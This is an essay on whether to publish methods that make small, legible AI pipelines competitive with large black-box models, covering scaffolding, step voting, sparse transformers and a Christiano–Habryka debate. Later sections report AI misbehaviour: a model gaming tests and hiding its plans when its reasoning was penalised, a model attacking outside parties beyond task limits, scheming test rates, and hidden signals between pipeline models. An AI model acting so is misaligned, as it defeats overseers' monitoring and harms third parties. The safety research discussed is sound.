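# Sharing methods that reduce reliance on large black-box AI models, when the same methods could strengthen the largest ones

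## Why a method for smaller models can also strengthen the largest ones

Some AI safety researchers try to build useful systems from small models whose steps people can read, so that fewer tasks depend on very large models that nobody understands. The techniques behind these systems may also make the very large models more capable, if the companies that train those models learn of them. A researcher who finds a good technique therefore has to decide whether to publish it, and anyone who reviews the work has to consider whether it should be published.

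### Models, compute and black boxes

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Nobody writes its rules by hand. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the usual procedure. A neural network, which is a web of simple calculating units arranged in layers, processes a great many examples, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. Those strengths, or weights, make up most of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The adjusting is called training, and training compute is the number of calculations it takes. For language models, a common rule of thumb allows six calculations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text:

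training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training costs rise with the size of the model and the amount of text it is trained on. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few organisations can afford this, so a handful of companies usually own the largest models, meaning those trained with the most compute at a given time.

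Training produces a very long list of numbers, from which people cannot simply read why a model behaves as it does. In a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, said that researchers have "no idea" how these systems work, then changed this to "basically no idea" when Greenberg pushed back. Leahy said he has no real explanation for why a GPT model gave a particular answer and cannot find the thoughts that led to it. Such a system is called a black box because people can observe its outputs but do not understand its internal reasons for them.

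The largest models are still black boxes, although the situation has improved a little since 2023. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some leading developers now supplement their safety tests with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works and represents concepts internally. It also says it is unclear how much practical value these techniques add over simpler ones.

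Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a research proposal, argues for depending less on large black-box models because developers cannot tell in advance what such models will be able to do. People discovered many of the abilities of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, long after its release. A system could become dangerous in the same way, without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues give a more mundane reason. A small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can affect all the applications built on it at once.

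One alternative to a large black-box model is a legible system, whose parts have defined tasks and pass each other results that people can read and check. Ordinary software, called a scaffold, splits up the work, calls small models for the parts that need a model, stores the results and operates any tools. The small models are still black boxes, but each does less, and people can inspect what passes between them.

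### The dilemma

The trouble arises in three steps.

1. A researcher finds a method that gets more useful work out of a small model.
2. Nothing in the method need be specific to small models.
3. Whoever owns the largest model can then use the method too, and so strengthens the very thing the researcher wanted people to rely on less.

The size of the model may matter little to a method, as AutoGPT shows. Enthusiasts were trying out this program in the spring of 2023. In Leahy's account, it is a loop around GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The loop gives the model a goal and asks for a list of things to do. It takes the first item, asks the model how to carry it out, runs the web search the model requests, pastes the results into the next prompt and asks what to do now. The loop is plain code that can call a stronger model as easily as a weaker one. Replacing a small model with a much larger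 one may take no more than changing a name in a settings file.

Ordinary research practice also suggests that methods for small models can strengthen large ones. The forum post *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* predicts that researchers who want more capable AI will get around compute shortages largely by experimenting on small models and extrapolating to bigger ones. If that is right, researchers would use small models to find methods meant for large ones. Safety researchers also count on this kind of transfer. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes that companies publish small copies of their models for outsiders to study, and cites recent work in which safety measures designed on smaller models also worked on larger ones. That work does not show that performance gains transfer equally well, but it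 would be odd to count on safety measures transferring while assuming that performance gains will not.

The words "need be" in step 2 leave room for methods that are specific to small models, and some methods are. If a scaffold helps because it catches mistakes that only a weak model makes, a strong model gains little from it. The dilemma could arise with any given method, and a researcher has to find out whether it does.

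The owners of the largest models would certainly find such methods useful. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from refinements after the main training run and from extra compute during use, and less from size alone. Developers are also putting more scaffolding around their models. Organising several calls to a model well is now close to these companies' main business, though a decade ago it might have seemed a minor concern to a company building a bigger model.

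### An invented example

Suppose a small research group builds a pipeline that fixes software bugs using four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each lightly adjusted for its own task. The first turns a user's complaint into a numbered list of things the program should do but doesn't. The second finds and quotes the relevant code. The third proposes a change and gives a reason for each altered line. The fourth checks the change against the list and sends it back if something is missing. An engineer can read what the models pass to each other at every stage.

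The group trained its 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took about 7.2 × 10²³ calculations. It then works out that a single model would need eight times as much training compute, or about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, to do the same repairs without the pipeline. That could mean a model of 64 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text, or one of about 23 billion parameters trained on nearly three times as much. The factor of eight is the method's compute multiplier, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to reach the same performance without the method.

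A multiplier saves the most money for whoever spends the most. If the group's training run cost $1 million, the pipeline saves it another $7 million. If the method works equally well for a company that spends $200 million on a run, it saves that company another $1.4 billion. The company could also drop the readable steps if it found that the system worked better when the four models exchanged something no engineer could follow. In that case, the owner of a large black box would benefit most from a method the group developed to make such systems less necessary.

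Publishing the method may not strengthen the largest models. It would do so only if the gain carries over to them and the companies that build them learn something new from the publication, and the group needs an estimate of each before it publishes. The carry-over is the share of a method's gain that remains when someone applies it to the largest models. It might be nearly all of the eightfold gain or nearly none, for instance if those models already plan and check their own repairs. Publication also wouldn't help a company that never hears of the method or already has something equivalent.

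### Where the dilemma came up

In a post on 25 February 2023, Conjecture announced a programme to build AI systems that reason in humanlike, traceable steps. The company said it would not share much technical detail for the time being. The only reason it gave was that "most other actors are racing" towards AI as powerful and general as possible. It did not explain which details a racing developer could use, or what for. It also described its approach as the slower path to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), which should make the approach unattractive to racing developers. Withholding the details makes sense only if some part of the work would speed up a developer who ignored the rest.

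A footnote in that post also uses the word "leak", but in a programmer's sense, in which a component leaks if it does unexpected things in the background that its simple description does not account for. In the discussion of what to publish, a leak is the spread of a method to developers who apply it to the largest models, whether through publication, rediscovery or a breach of confidence.

Leahy was blunter in the interview of June 2023. He expected the first partly safe systems, including his own company's, to be powerful and brittle. A careful user who followed a long manual could get valuable work out of them, but there would be straightforward ways to break the safety guarantees, and he said that "often breaking those safety guarantees will make the system stronger". His example was putting such a system in an AutoGPT-style loop and telling it to build nanotechnology. He said that if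 the systems leaked onto the internet, people who wished others harm would remove the safety measures and everyone would die. He wanted nation-state-level security and no trail of papers from which someone could reconstruct the design, and he asked everyone to "stop publishing".

This forecast concerns systems that nobody had built, and Leahy backed it with a thought experiment, so it doesn't establish how likely a catastrophe is. He also conflates the theft of a finished system with the spread of knowledge about how to build one. The remark about guarantees is more useful. If a limit on a system reduces its performance, a developer who cares only about performance has a reason to remove the limit and keep everything else. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, by an outside reader, cites another interview in which Leahy said that one could probably make such a system superhuman just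 by changing some variables.

Leahy also mentioned that he had worried about AutoGPT-like programs for years and had mostly kept quiet about them. Other people built them anyway. With an idea as simple as a loop around a model, one expert's silence may have delayed the risk but did not prevent it.

The reply's author makes two objections. The first is that Conjecture's design resembles AutoGPT and similar projects, which looked "cute" at the time but would later offer a ready-made way to multiply the abilities of a more capable model. The second is that secrecy might not be enough, because even without a breach, news that a new design worked would move other developers to replicate it, perhaps with less caution. Secrecy also made the plan hard for outsiders to check, since a reviewer needs much the same facts as a competitor would. *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, by three readers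 of the February post, asks whether the approach could compete with black boxes, and concedes that a satisfactory answer to some of its questions might reveal hazardous information.

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, took nearly the opposite view in July 2023. He argued that sharing information about the capabilities and limits of AI systems, especially agents built from language models and scaffolds, significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI, even if it also attracts investment. He thought that agents that work in readable steps were an unusually safe way to build powerful systems, though he was ambivalent about deliberately speeding up their development.

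*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes a more recent case for openness in interpretability research. It accepts that published findings about a model's inner workings can help attackers get around its safeguards, but concludes that this doesn't justify restricting the research, because openness also lets outsiders check results and find hidden failures. This conclusion only partly applies to methods that could strengthen the largest models. A developer can test its safeguards before release against attackers who know everything about them, but testing can't undo an eightfold gain once a competitor has it. There is little written debate about dual-use safety work in general. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* says its author had not seen anyone set out the arguments clearly, and calls for more public discussion.

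### Released weights and copied models

People often discuss this dilemma together with two other problems that have different remedies. One is the misuse of models whose weights anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that users have already retrained thousands of open text models to switch off their safeguards, and that enough retraining can undo the safeguards of any model. A company that keeps its weights private can patch or withdraw a hazardous model. The harm there comes from what people do with a finished model, whereas this dilemma concerns the sharing of methods. The invented research group could keep all its weights private and still give the largest developers their gain by publishing a four-page paper. Releasing the weights of its 8-billion-parameter model without describing the pipeline would tell those developers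 very little.

The other problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. It is inexpensive, and Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples. They add that distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot directly improve the best models, although it can quickly spread advanced abilities to people who could not have developed them. Distillation therefore transfers capability from large models to small ones, while the dilemma concerns methods for small models that also strengthen large ones. If part of the invented pipeline's eightfold gain came from training the four small models on a much larger model's answers, that part would be of little use to the owner of the largest model, who has no stronger model to copy.

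## Establishing that a method reduces reliance on large models

The invented bug-fixing pipeline runs on four small models, but it may still depend on a large one. If the research group trained those models on a larger model's answers, the larger model did part of the work in advance. A method reduces reliance on a large model if the system can do the job about as well without it. A reviewer therefore has to check whether a large model helped to build the system, whether one answers some requests while the system runs, and whether one scored the results. These checks don't show whether people understand how the smaller system works.

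### Ways of doing without a large model

A single large model fixing a bug reads the complaint, decides where to look, keeps track of what it has tried and writes the change, all in one long text. In the invented pipeline, engineers decided once how to divide the job, the scaffold keeps track of progress in ordinary files, and each small model is given only what its task requires. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) explains why weaker models can cope with work divided this way. A language model writes each new step with all its earlier steps in its context, and its output becomes less reliable as that text grows. A model given only the material for one step avoids this problem.

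When a method divides a task among small models, a person or a model still has to choose the division. In some systems, a large model writes the plan and small models carry it out. The large model then answers fewer requests, but it still does the hardest part, and the system doesn't work without it.

The invented group also trained each of its models on examples of a single task, such as complaints paired with good numbered lists. Agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks, often send every request to one large general model, even a request to put a date into a standard format. Small specialised models could handle the routine requests and leave the unusual ones to the large model. Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argue for using small models this way in a position paper, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). Nvidia sells the chips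 that such models run on and would gain if cheap agents became common. Meyerson and colleagues cite the paper as a sign that companies already divide work among small models to improve reliability and reduce cost.

A larger model is often the cheapest source of training examples. Distillation of this kind uses the large model during training but not in the running system, so the small model keeps working if the large model's owner withdraws it. But when the group wants to add a new programming language, it has to go back to the large model or pay people to write examples. Distillation therefore reduces how often people use large models more than it reduces their need for someone to build them.

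A small model can also make up for its size by using more computation on each answer. A large model is worth its price partly because its first answer is more often right, but a small one may do as well if it works through the problem at greater length, or produces several answers and keeps the best. This moves some of the computation from training to use. Producing several answers also requires a way to pick the best one. If the answers are programs, the scaffold can run them to see which ones work. But if a large model does the picking, the system relies on that model for every answer.

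### Voting on each step

Voting does not require a judge. If a single mistake ruins a 1,000-step task, a small model that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about once in 23,000 attempts.

Under the voting rule that Meyerson and colleagues use, the scaffold keeps asking for the same step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If there are only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and each vote is independent of the rest, the right answer wins with probability

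p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

This is because every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead has a counterpart in which each vote is flipped and the wrong answer ends k votes ahead. The original has k more right votes and k fewer wrong votes than its counterpart, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. This ratio is the same for every pair, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins. With p = 0.99, the odds are 99 to 1 for a single vote and 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1, when the winner must lead by three.

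| Lead required (k) | Average calls per step | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that 1,000 steps contain an error | Chance that 1,048,575 steps contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 | 1 in 100 | over 99.99% | almost certain |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,802 | 9.7% | almost certain |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,300 | 0.1% | 66% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 0.001% | 1.1% |

With about three times as many calls, a chain that almost always failed now fails about once in a thousand attempts. Longer tasks need only slightly larger leads, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

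The saving depends on voting after every step. If each call had to produce many steps, few calls would get them all right, and the vote would have few correct answers to count. In Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, asking for m steps per call multiplies the cost by roughly 1/p^(m−1), where p is the probability of getting a single step right. With p = 0.99 and all 1,000 steps in one call, the cost increases by a factor of about 23,000.

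The calculation also assumes that the model has the same chance of success at every step. Suppose the wording of one step among the thousand misleads the model, so that it answers correctly only 40% of the time. That step barely changes the model's average accuracy of 99%, but with k = 3 the right answer wins the vote there only 23% of the time, so the whole chain fails in at least 77% of attempts. Extra votes make this worse, because voting helps only where the right answer is already the most likely one. With k = 10, the right answer wins less than 2% of the time. Errors that recur when the model tries the same step again are called correlated errors.

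### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues, at the IT company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, tested the idea on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Other researchers had earlier found that advanced reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution could manage five or six disks. Beyond that, their success rate fell to zero.

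In the new system, called MAKER, each call produces a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passes to the next call. The scaffold throws away any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because in early experiments the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in such cases. An answer had to lead by three votes to win. Using OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

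The formula predicts this result. For responses of ordinary length, the model's error rate was about one in a thousand, and at that rate a lead of three should give an error-free run about 99.9% of the time.

Before the full run, the researchers measured several models' error rates on a sample of steps. Relatively small models made about as few mistakes as more advanced reasoning models, so the reasoning models weren't worth their price for this job. Choosing gpt-4.1-mini over the other proprietary models saved thousands of dollars. gpt-oss-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, had the lowest projected cost, but the researchers didn't use it because OpenAI's service was more dependable than the one hosting the open model. That reason is sensible, but the choice makes the result harder to use as evidence about reliance on large models, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of gpt-4.1-mini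 and outsiders can't tell whether a larger model helped to train it.

Some errors in the run were also correlated. In a preliminary test on 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both of two separate attempts. In the full run, when the researchers counted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, they found many more steps whose first two votes were both wrong than the one or two expected if errors were independent. Discarding such responses removed some of these cases, but step 10,241 still needed 18 votes. In the sample wrong answers for that step, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and proposed the same illegal move, but wrote down the resulting position in two different ways, so the scaffold counted them as different answers. If the positions had matched too, those votes would have been counted together against the right answer. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording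 the prompt between votes to reduce such correlated errors, and using different models for different roles.

The main limit on this evidence is that every prompt contained the strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. The researchers acknowledge that a short program can follow the same rule. They wanted to study how reliably models carry out instructions, not whether models can devise them, and they found that a cheap model can follow simple instructions for a very long time. In a real project, a large model usually also has to work out what the instructions should be.

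A smaller experiment partly addresses this. Copies of gpt-4.1-mini split a multiplication into two simpler problems, voted on the split, solved the parts and combined the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The models had to work out how to split each problem themselves, but a pocket calculator can already do these multiplications. Neither experiment shows that small models can do the open-ended planning that people buy access to large models for.

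### Models built to be understood

In all of these methods, the small models remain opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make language models easier to understand by forcing most of their weights to be zero. They trained the models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron was connected to only a few others and the model was less able to spread one idea across many neurons.

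The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. In one task, the model has to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with everything else held at its average activity. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and a later part of the model copies that information to the place where the text should close. When the researchers removed only the nodes in a task's circuit, performance on that task collapsed.

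The most convincing check tested a prediction about the circuit that determines whether a model closes one bracket or two. The circuit averages over the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Nobody has found a way to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Working out each of three circuits took a researcher about a day, and those circuits were chosen because they looked simple. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that people can explain a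 substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models, but it too studied small models.

A sparse model is therefore less of a black box, but it doesn't replace a large model for any task. Its compute multiplier is far below one, because an ordinary model can reach the same performance with a hundredth or a thousandth of the compute. Gao and colleagues also propose a use that keeps the large model in place. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned a translation between the two. When they changed a part of the sparse model that they understood and used the translation to apply that change to the ordinary model, its output changed as expected. They suggest doing the same with a leading model on a narrow subject such as deception. If this worked, people would understand the large model better and might well rely on it more.

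### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture announced its Cognitive Emulation programme in February 2023, using the word "Magic" for black-box computation. Under the programme, builders should use as little Magic as they can and record where and why they use it. They should also understand the system well enough to predict its abilities and keep them within the human range. As a test, they should be able to substitute these systems for the people in any scheme without drastically changing how the scheme behaves.

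Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) turned these aims into instructions for builders. They should train models for specific, predictable tasks, assemble systems from components, use large language models sparingly, and keep a person involved throughout. They should not depend on the most capable model available, release autonomous agents, or use end-to-end training, which rewards a whole system for its final results without prescribing the steps in between.

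The rules describe what a reviewer should look for but don't set limits. A system that calls a large model once per task might count as using it sparingly, even if all the difficult reasoning happens in that call. The record-keeping rule is more useful in practice because a reviewer can ask to see the record.

By the end of 2024 the company had begun to describe the work as a form of software engineering. Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, set out five phases:

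1. Build a platform on which developers can write and run programs that call language models.
2. Design a programming language for such programs.
3. Combine many small programs into larger systems without losing track of what the whole can do.
4. Teach a model new knowledge piece by piece, and check what it concludes from each piece.
5. Write programs that reproduce the way people reason.

At that point, users could try an unfinished platform, tactics.dev, and an early version of the language, CTAC, which Leahy and Alfour called a proof of concept. On the platform, developers could use a single line of code to query a language model and make the result available as a web service. They could also switch between outside companies' models. The platform made programs around a model easier to write and inspect, but it did not make the model smaller.

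Leahy and Alfour illustrated the third phase with Voyager, a system by other researchers in which GPT-4 learned to play Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote short programs for tasks such as making a chest, and later programs reused earlier ones. The system stored what it learned as code that people could read and keep using without GPT-4, though learning anything new still required GPT-4. The library of programs also became messier as it grew. Early programs had sensible general names, while later ones included "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". Each program is readable, but a library of thousands of overlapping ones would be hard to understand.

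Nobody knows everything a downloaded model has already learned, which is a problem for every system built on one. The fourth phase dealt with this problem. Leahy and Alfour wanted to start from an "empty" language model, trained on patterns but not on facts, and add facts one at a time. They said this was too expensive for the company, so its researchers worked on adjusting existing models instead. They reported significant progress but gave no measurements.

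Conjecture's company history, *Our Story*, describes a team that built its own language models as well as the systems around them. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from superintelligent AI. Companies close for many reasons, so this isn't evidence that the design fails. But neither the 2023 introduction nor the roadmap compares a Cognitive Emulation system with a single large model on the same job. A reviewer will find design principles in them, but no result showing whether the approach reduces reliance on large models.

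### Finding the hidden large model

A reviewer can check a claim of reduced reliance in six steps.

1. List every model call. Use the logs of real runs, because a diagram may leave out retries, emergency fallbacks and tools that call a model of their own. Record which model answered, who owns it and how often the system used it.
2. Trace the training. Find out who or what wrote the examples for each small model, and whether the model it started from was itself distilled from a larger one.
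3. Ask who planned the work. A large model may have divided up the task or written the prompts, and may have to do so again for the next task.
4. Ask who scored the results. If a large model acted as judge, check a sample by other means, such as running the repaired programs or asking people.
5. Remove the large model and test again, on tasks that nobody used while building the system. Give the single large model in the comparison the same tools and the same number of attempts, or the comparison will partly measure the scaffold.
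6. Write down any dependence that remains, and whether it arises once, at every update or at every use.

Suppose the group behind the invented pipeline reports that it repaired 60 of 100 test bugs. The logs contain a fifth model call that the diagram leaves out. When the checking model has rejected a change three times, the scaffold sends the bug to a large commercial model. That model made 12 of the 60 repairs, and 48 remain when the group switches it off. The same commercial model had judged whether each repair worked. When engineers run the programs' own tests instead, seven of the 48 fail, which leaves 41. Finally, the group trained its first small model on lists that a large model wrote. When the group retrains that small model on lists written by engineers, the total falls to 38.

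The estimate that a single model would need eight times the training compute now has to be recalculated, because matching 38 repairs may take a much smaller model than matching 60. The single model's repairs also need rescoring, since the same lenient judge may have passed some that don't work.

The pipeline relies on the fallback model every time it is used, and would lose a fifth of its reported repairs if the owner raised the price or withdrew the model. The judge affected only what people believed the pipeline could do. Of the three corrections, the lists matter least, because the group needed them only once and engineers could replace them with a loss of three repairs. If nobody can afford to retrain without the teacher, the group should say so and describe the pipeline as independent of large models in use but not in training.

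### Small systems that are still black boxes

Even if the invented pipeline passes all of these checks and contains no trace of a large model, engineers may not understand it. They can see the list the fourth model worked from and its verdict, but the reason the model writes down may not be what led to that verdict.

The messages between the models can also stop meaning what they appear to mean. The group might train the pipeline end to end, adjusting all four models together according to whether the bug disappears. This training would not reward the models for keeping their notes accurate or complete. The first model might still produce a numbered list, but its choice of words could begin to carry signals that only the second model responds to. The pipeline would then be much closer to a single 32-billion-parameter black box, even though its parameter count had not changed.

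Engineers can test whether a pipeline's written notes actually guide its bug repairs. In one test, an engineer rewrites the notes in different words with the same meaning and runs the rest of the pipeline on the new version. If it repairs far fewer bugs, the models may have been using something in the notes that the engineer didn't see. They may also just be sensitive to unfamiliar wording, so the drop needs a closer look before anyone concludes that the notes contain a hidden code. In another test, the engineer replaces a note with one about a different bug. If the pipeline still makes the right repair, the note wasn't guiding it.

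Even honest messages are of little use if there are too many to read. The million-step run required at least three responses for each move, so more than three million in all. The shortest response that Meyerson and colleagues print from the first round of voting is 256 tokens long. If every response were that short, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 20 working years to read them all. Nobody needs to read them for the Towers of Hanoi, because a few lines of code can check every move against the rules. But no simple program can check whether the invented pipeline gave a good reason for each line it altered. Engineers would have to read a sample, and a sample of a few hundred would probably miss a fault that appears once in ten thousand repairs.

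## Judging whether the resulting system is safer

A pipeline of small models can be just as dangerous as a large model. If it is no safer than a large model of equal capability, it offers no safety benefit to offset the risk of a leak. Capability has to be equal in this comparison because a weak system usually does less harm than a strong one, whatever its design. After the corrections, the invented bug-fixing pipeline repairs 38 test bugs out of 100. It should be compared with a single model that also repairs 38, because either one would probably cause less damage than a single model that repairs 90.

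### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano's case for openness in July 2023 included an argument that agents built from language models and scaffolds are safer than larger models of the same capability. It has four premises:

1. A better scaffold lets people reach a given capability with weaker individual models.
2. People can read what the parts pass to each other, because people designed the interfaces.
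3. Each step is one that a human would approve, because the model chooses steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly.
4. Deception is likelier in a complex model that developers optimise end to end. The worry is a model that behaves well in training only because this serves some other aim.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that this described a narrow kind of agent that developers were unlikely to keep building. He expected end-to-end reinforcement learning to be the fastest route to capable agents. In this method, developers let a model attempt long tasks in complicated environments, score the outcomes, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. He thought the resulting agents would be hard to audit, and that this was among the worst ways AI could develop.

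Christiano did not intend his argument to cover systems optimised end to end, and he thought better scaffolds would matter little for them. The two men mainly disagreed about which kind of agent would prevail. This matters for publication because other developers could take a method and train away its readable steps. A reviewer judging the pipeline itself can ask the group how it trained the models.

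### Weaker models for the same work

Habryka doubted the first premise because AutoGPT didn't work. He knew of no non-contrived task where handing a sub-problem to a separate process worked better than a well-written prompt. When another participant pointed to Voyager, the Minecraft system, he accepted the example but guessed that OpenAI would solve such a problem mostly with reinforcement learning.

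*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) now provides better evidence. It tests a scaffold that stores a long text outside the model and lets the model write code to inspect the text and to call other models on pieces of it. The paper compares GPT-5 alone, GPT-5 in the scaffold without calls to other models, and GPT-5 in the full scaffold, where the cheaper GPT-5-mini handles the pieces. The scores are out of 100.

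| Task | GPT-5 alone | Scaffold without delegation | Scaffold with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Questions that draw on several of 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Labelling and adding up nearly every entry in a dataset | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Comparing nearly every pair of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

GPT-5 alone did badly on the first two tasks partly because some of the texts were too long for it. Most of the improvement on those tasks came from keeping the text outside the model, and delegation added three or four points. Delegation added 20 and 14 points on the other two tasks, where the system had to examine almost all of the text. Habryka's doubt was reasonable in 2023, but delegation now clearly helps with some kinds of work.

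Zhang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use the scaffold, and it approached plain GPT-5's performance on three of their long-text tasks. This is close to what the first premise requires. But the small model was trained on 1,000 records of a 480-billion-parameter model using the scaffold, and it struggled without that training. The tasks also mainly test whether a system can cope with more text than a model handles well at once. A small model that can do this may still be much worse than GPT-5 at deciding how to fix an unfamiliar bug.

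### Readable steps

Habryka disputed the second premise. He argued that training already favoured short answers, which pushes planning inside the model, and that training on long tasks would push it further inside. He also expected the code that models write for sub-problems to become harder to read.

An experiment from 2026 gives each side something. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, used end-to-end reinforcement learning to teach a model when to split a task and hand parts of it to copies of itself. Each copy can do the same, and training adjusts all of them together as a single model. A copy's reward is

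reward = own success + λ × (share of its sub-tasks that succeed)

where λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. The researchers used λ = 0.4 for questions about long documents and λ = 0 for a crafting game, where the model already delegated a little before training. The trained agents solved much harder tasks than they had seen in training, sometimes delegating through ten levels.

Training of the kind Habryka predicted produced the division into sub-tasks that Christiano hoped for. A copy passes on its goal in writing, but the result it gets back can be any data object, in whatever format suits the next calculation. The reward does nothing to keep these messages readable, just as in the invented pipeline when the group trains it end to end, so more training could make them harder to follow.

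### Steps a human would approve

Christiano thought that an agent like AutoGPT applies, at every step, a model's sense of what people find acceptable, so even 2023 models would avoid a sub-plan that people would reject. Such an agent also doesn't need a measurable target, which would invite reward hacking (scoring well without doing the job). Habryka answered that models trained on human ratings already pursue a messy mixture of aims, including flattery.

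Training on outcomes makes the third premise much weaker. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes research in which OpenAI used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger model during training. When asked to write a complex function, the stronger model wrote one that returned "true", because the tests checked only that the program finished. It often wrote such plans in plain English. When the researchers penalised it for this, it kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans.

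More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra completed an attack on outside parties in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In its reasoning, Astra often recognised what the task allowed and then went further. A person reading the reasoning as it was written could have stopped the model, but writing it out did not by itself prevent the attacks. Attacks became much rarer when the researchers stated that anything not listed was off limits.

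Christiano could reply that both models come from the training he warned about. He preferred to reward a step based on an overseer's opinion of it, not its results. In the invented pipeline, the third model would earn its reward when an engineer judged a proposed change sensible, before anyone ran it. Training on outcomes would reward the model when the bug disappeared, even if it had deleted the feature that contained the bug. Christiano thought that training on the overseer's opinion was about as safe as copying human examples. Another participant objected that a model can also learn to exploit an overseer's mistakes, which seems right. The third premise is plausible if the pipeline's builders rewarded sensible steps, but much less so if they rewarded only results.

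### Deception and size

The fourth premise has the least direct evidence. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports tests, run with the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, of how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to the task. The reasoning model o3 did so in 13% of cases and the smaller o4-mini in 8.7%. Special training cut these rates to 0.4% and 0.3%, though the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. The gap between o3 and o4-mini fits the premise, but the two also differ in ability and training, so comparing them can't show how much size alone contributes.

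Small models don't reliably become easier to monitor as they improve, either. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model became more monitorable as it got better at mathematics, but often less so as it got better in other subjects. For a 4-billion-parameter model, better performance went with lower monitorability in mathematics and higher monitorability in coding. Christiano still has a fair theoretical argument that training four models separately gives them less opportunity to develop a shared hidden aim than training one large model on everything. A reviewer should treat that argument as a reason to run tests.

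### What the two expected

Christiano offered to bet that the gaps would widen between a model's snap judgements, its answers after a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer), and its answers when it can also use tools. He gave a 50% chance that splitting tasks among calls that each see only part of the context would help about as much as chain of thought. He guessed that end-to-end optimisation would add little, and that models trained this way would keep using steps that at least look understandable to people.

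Habryka expected end-to-end optimisation to make a big difference. He predicted that chains of thought would become less faithful as models improved, and that models would come to do most of their reasoning internally. He had no strong view on tool use and declined to bet on how readable the models' code would be. They didn't settle on terms for any bet.

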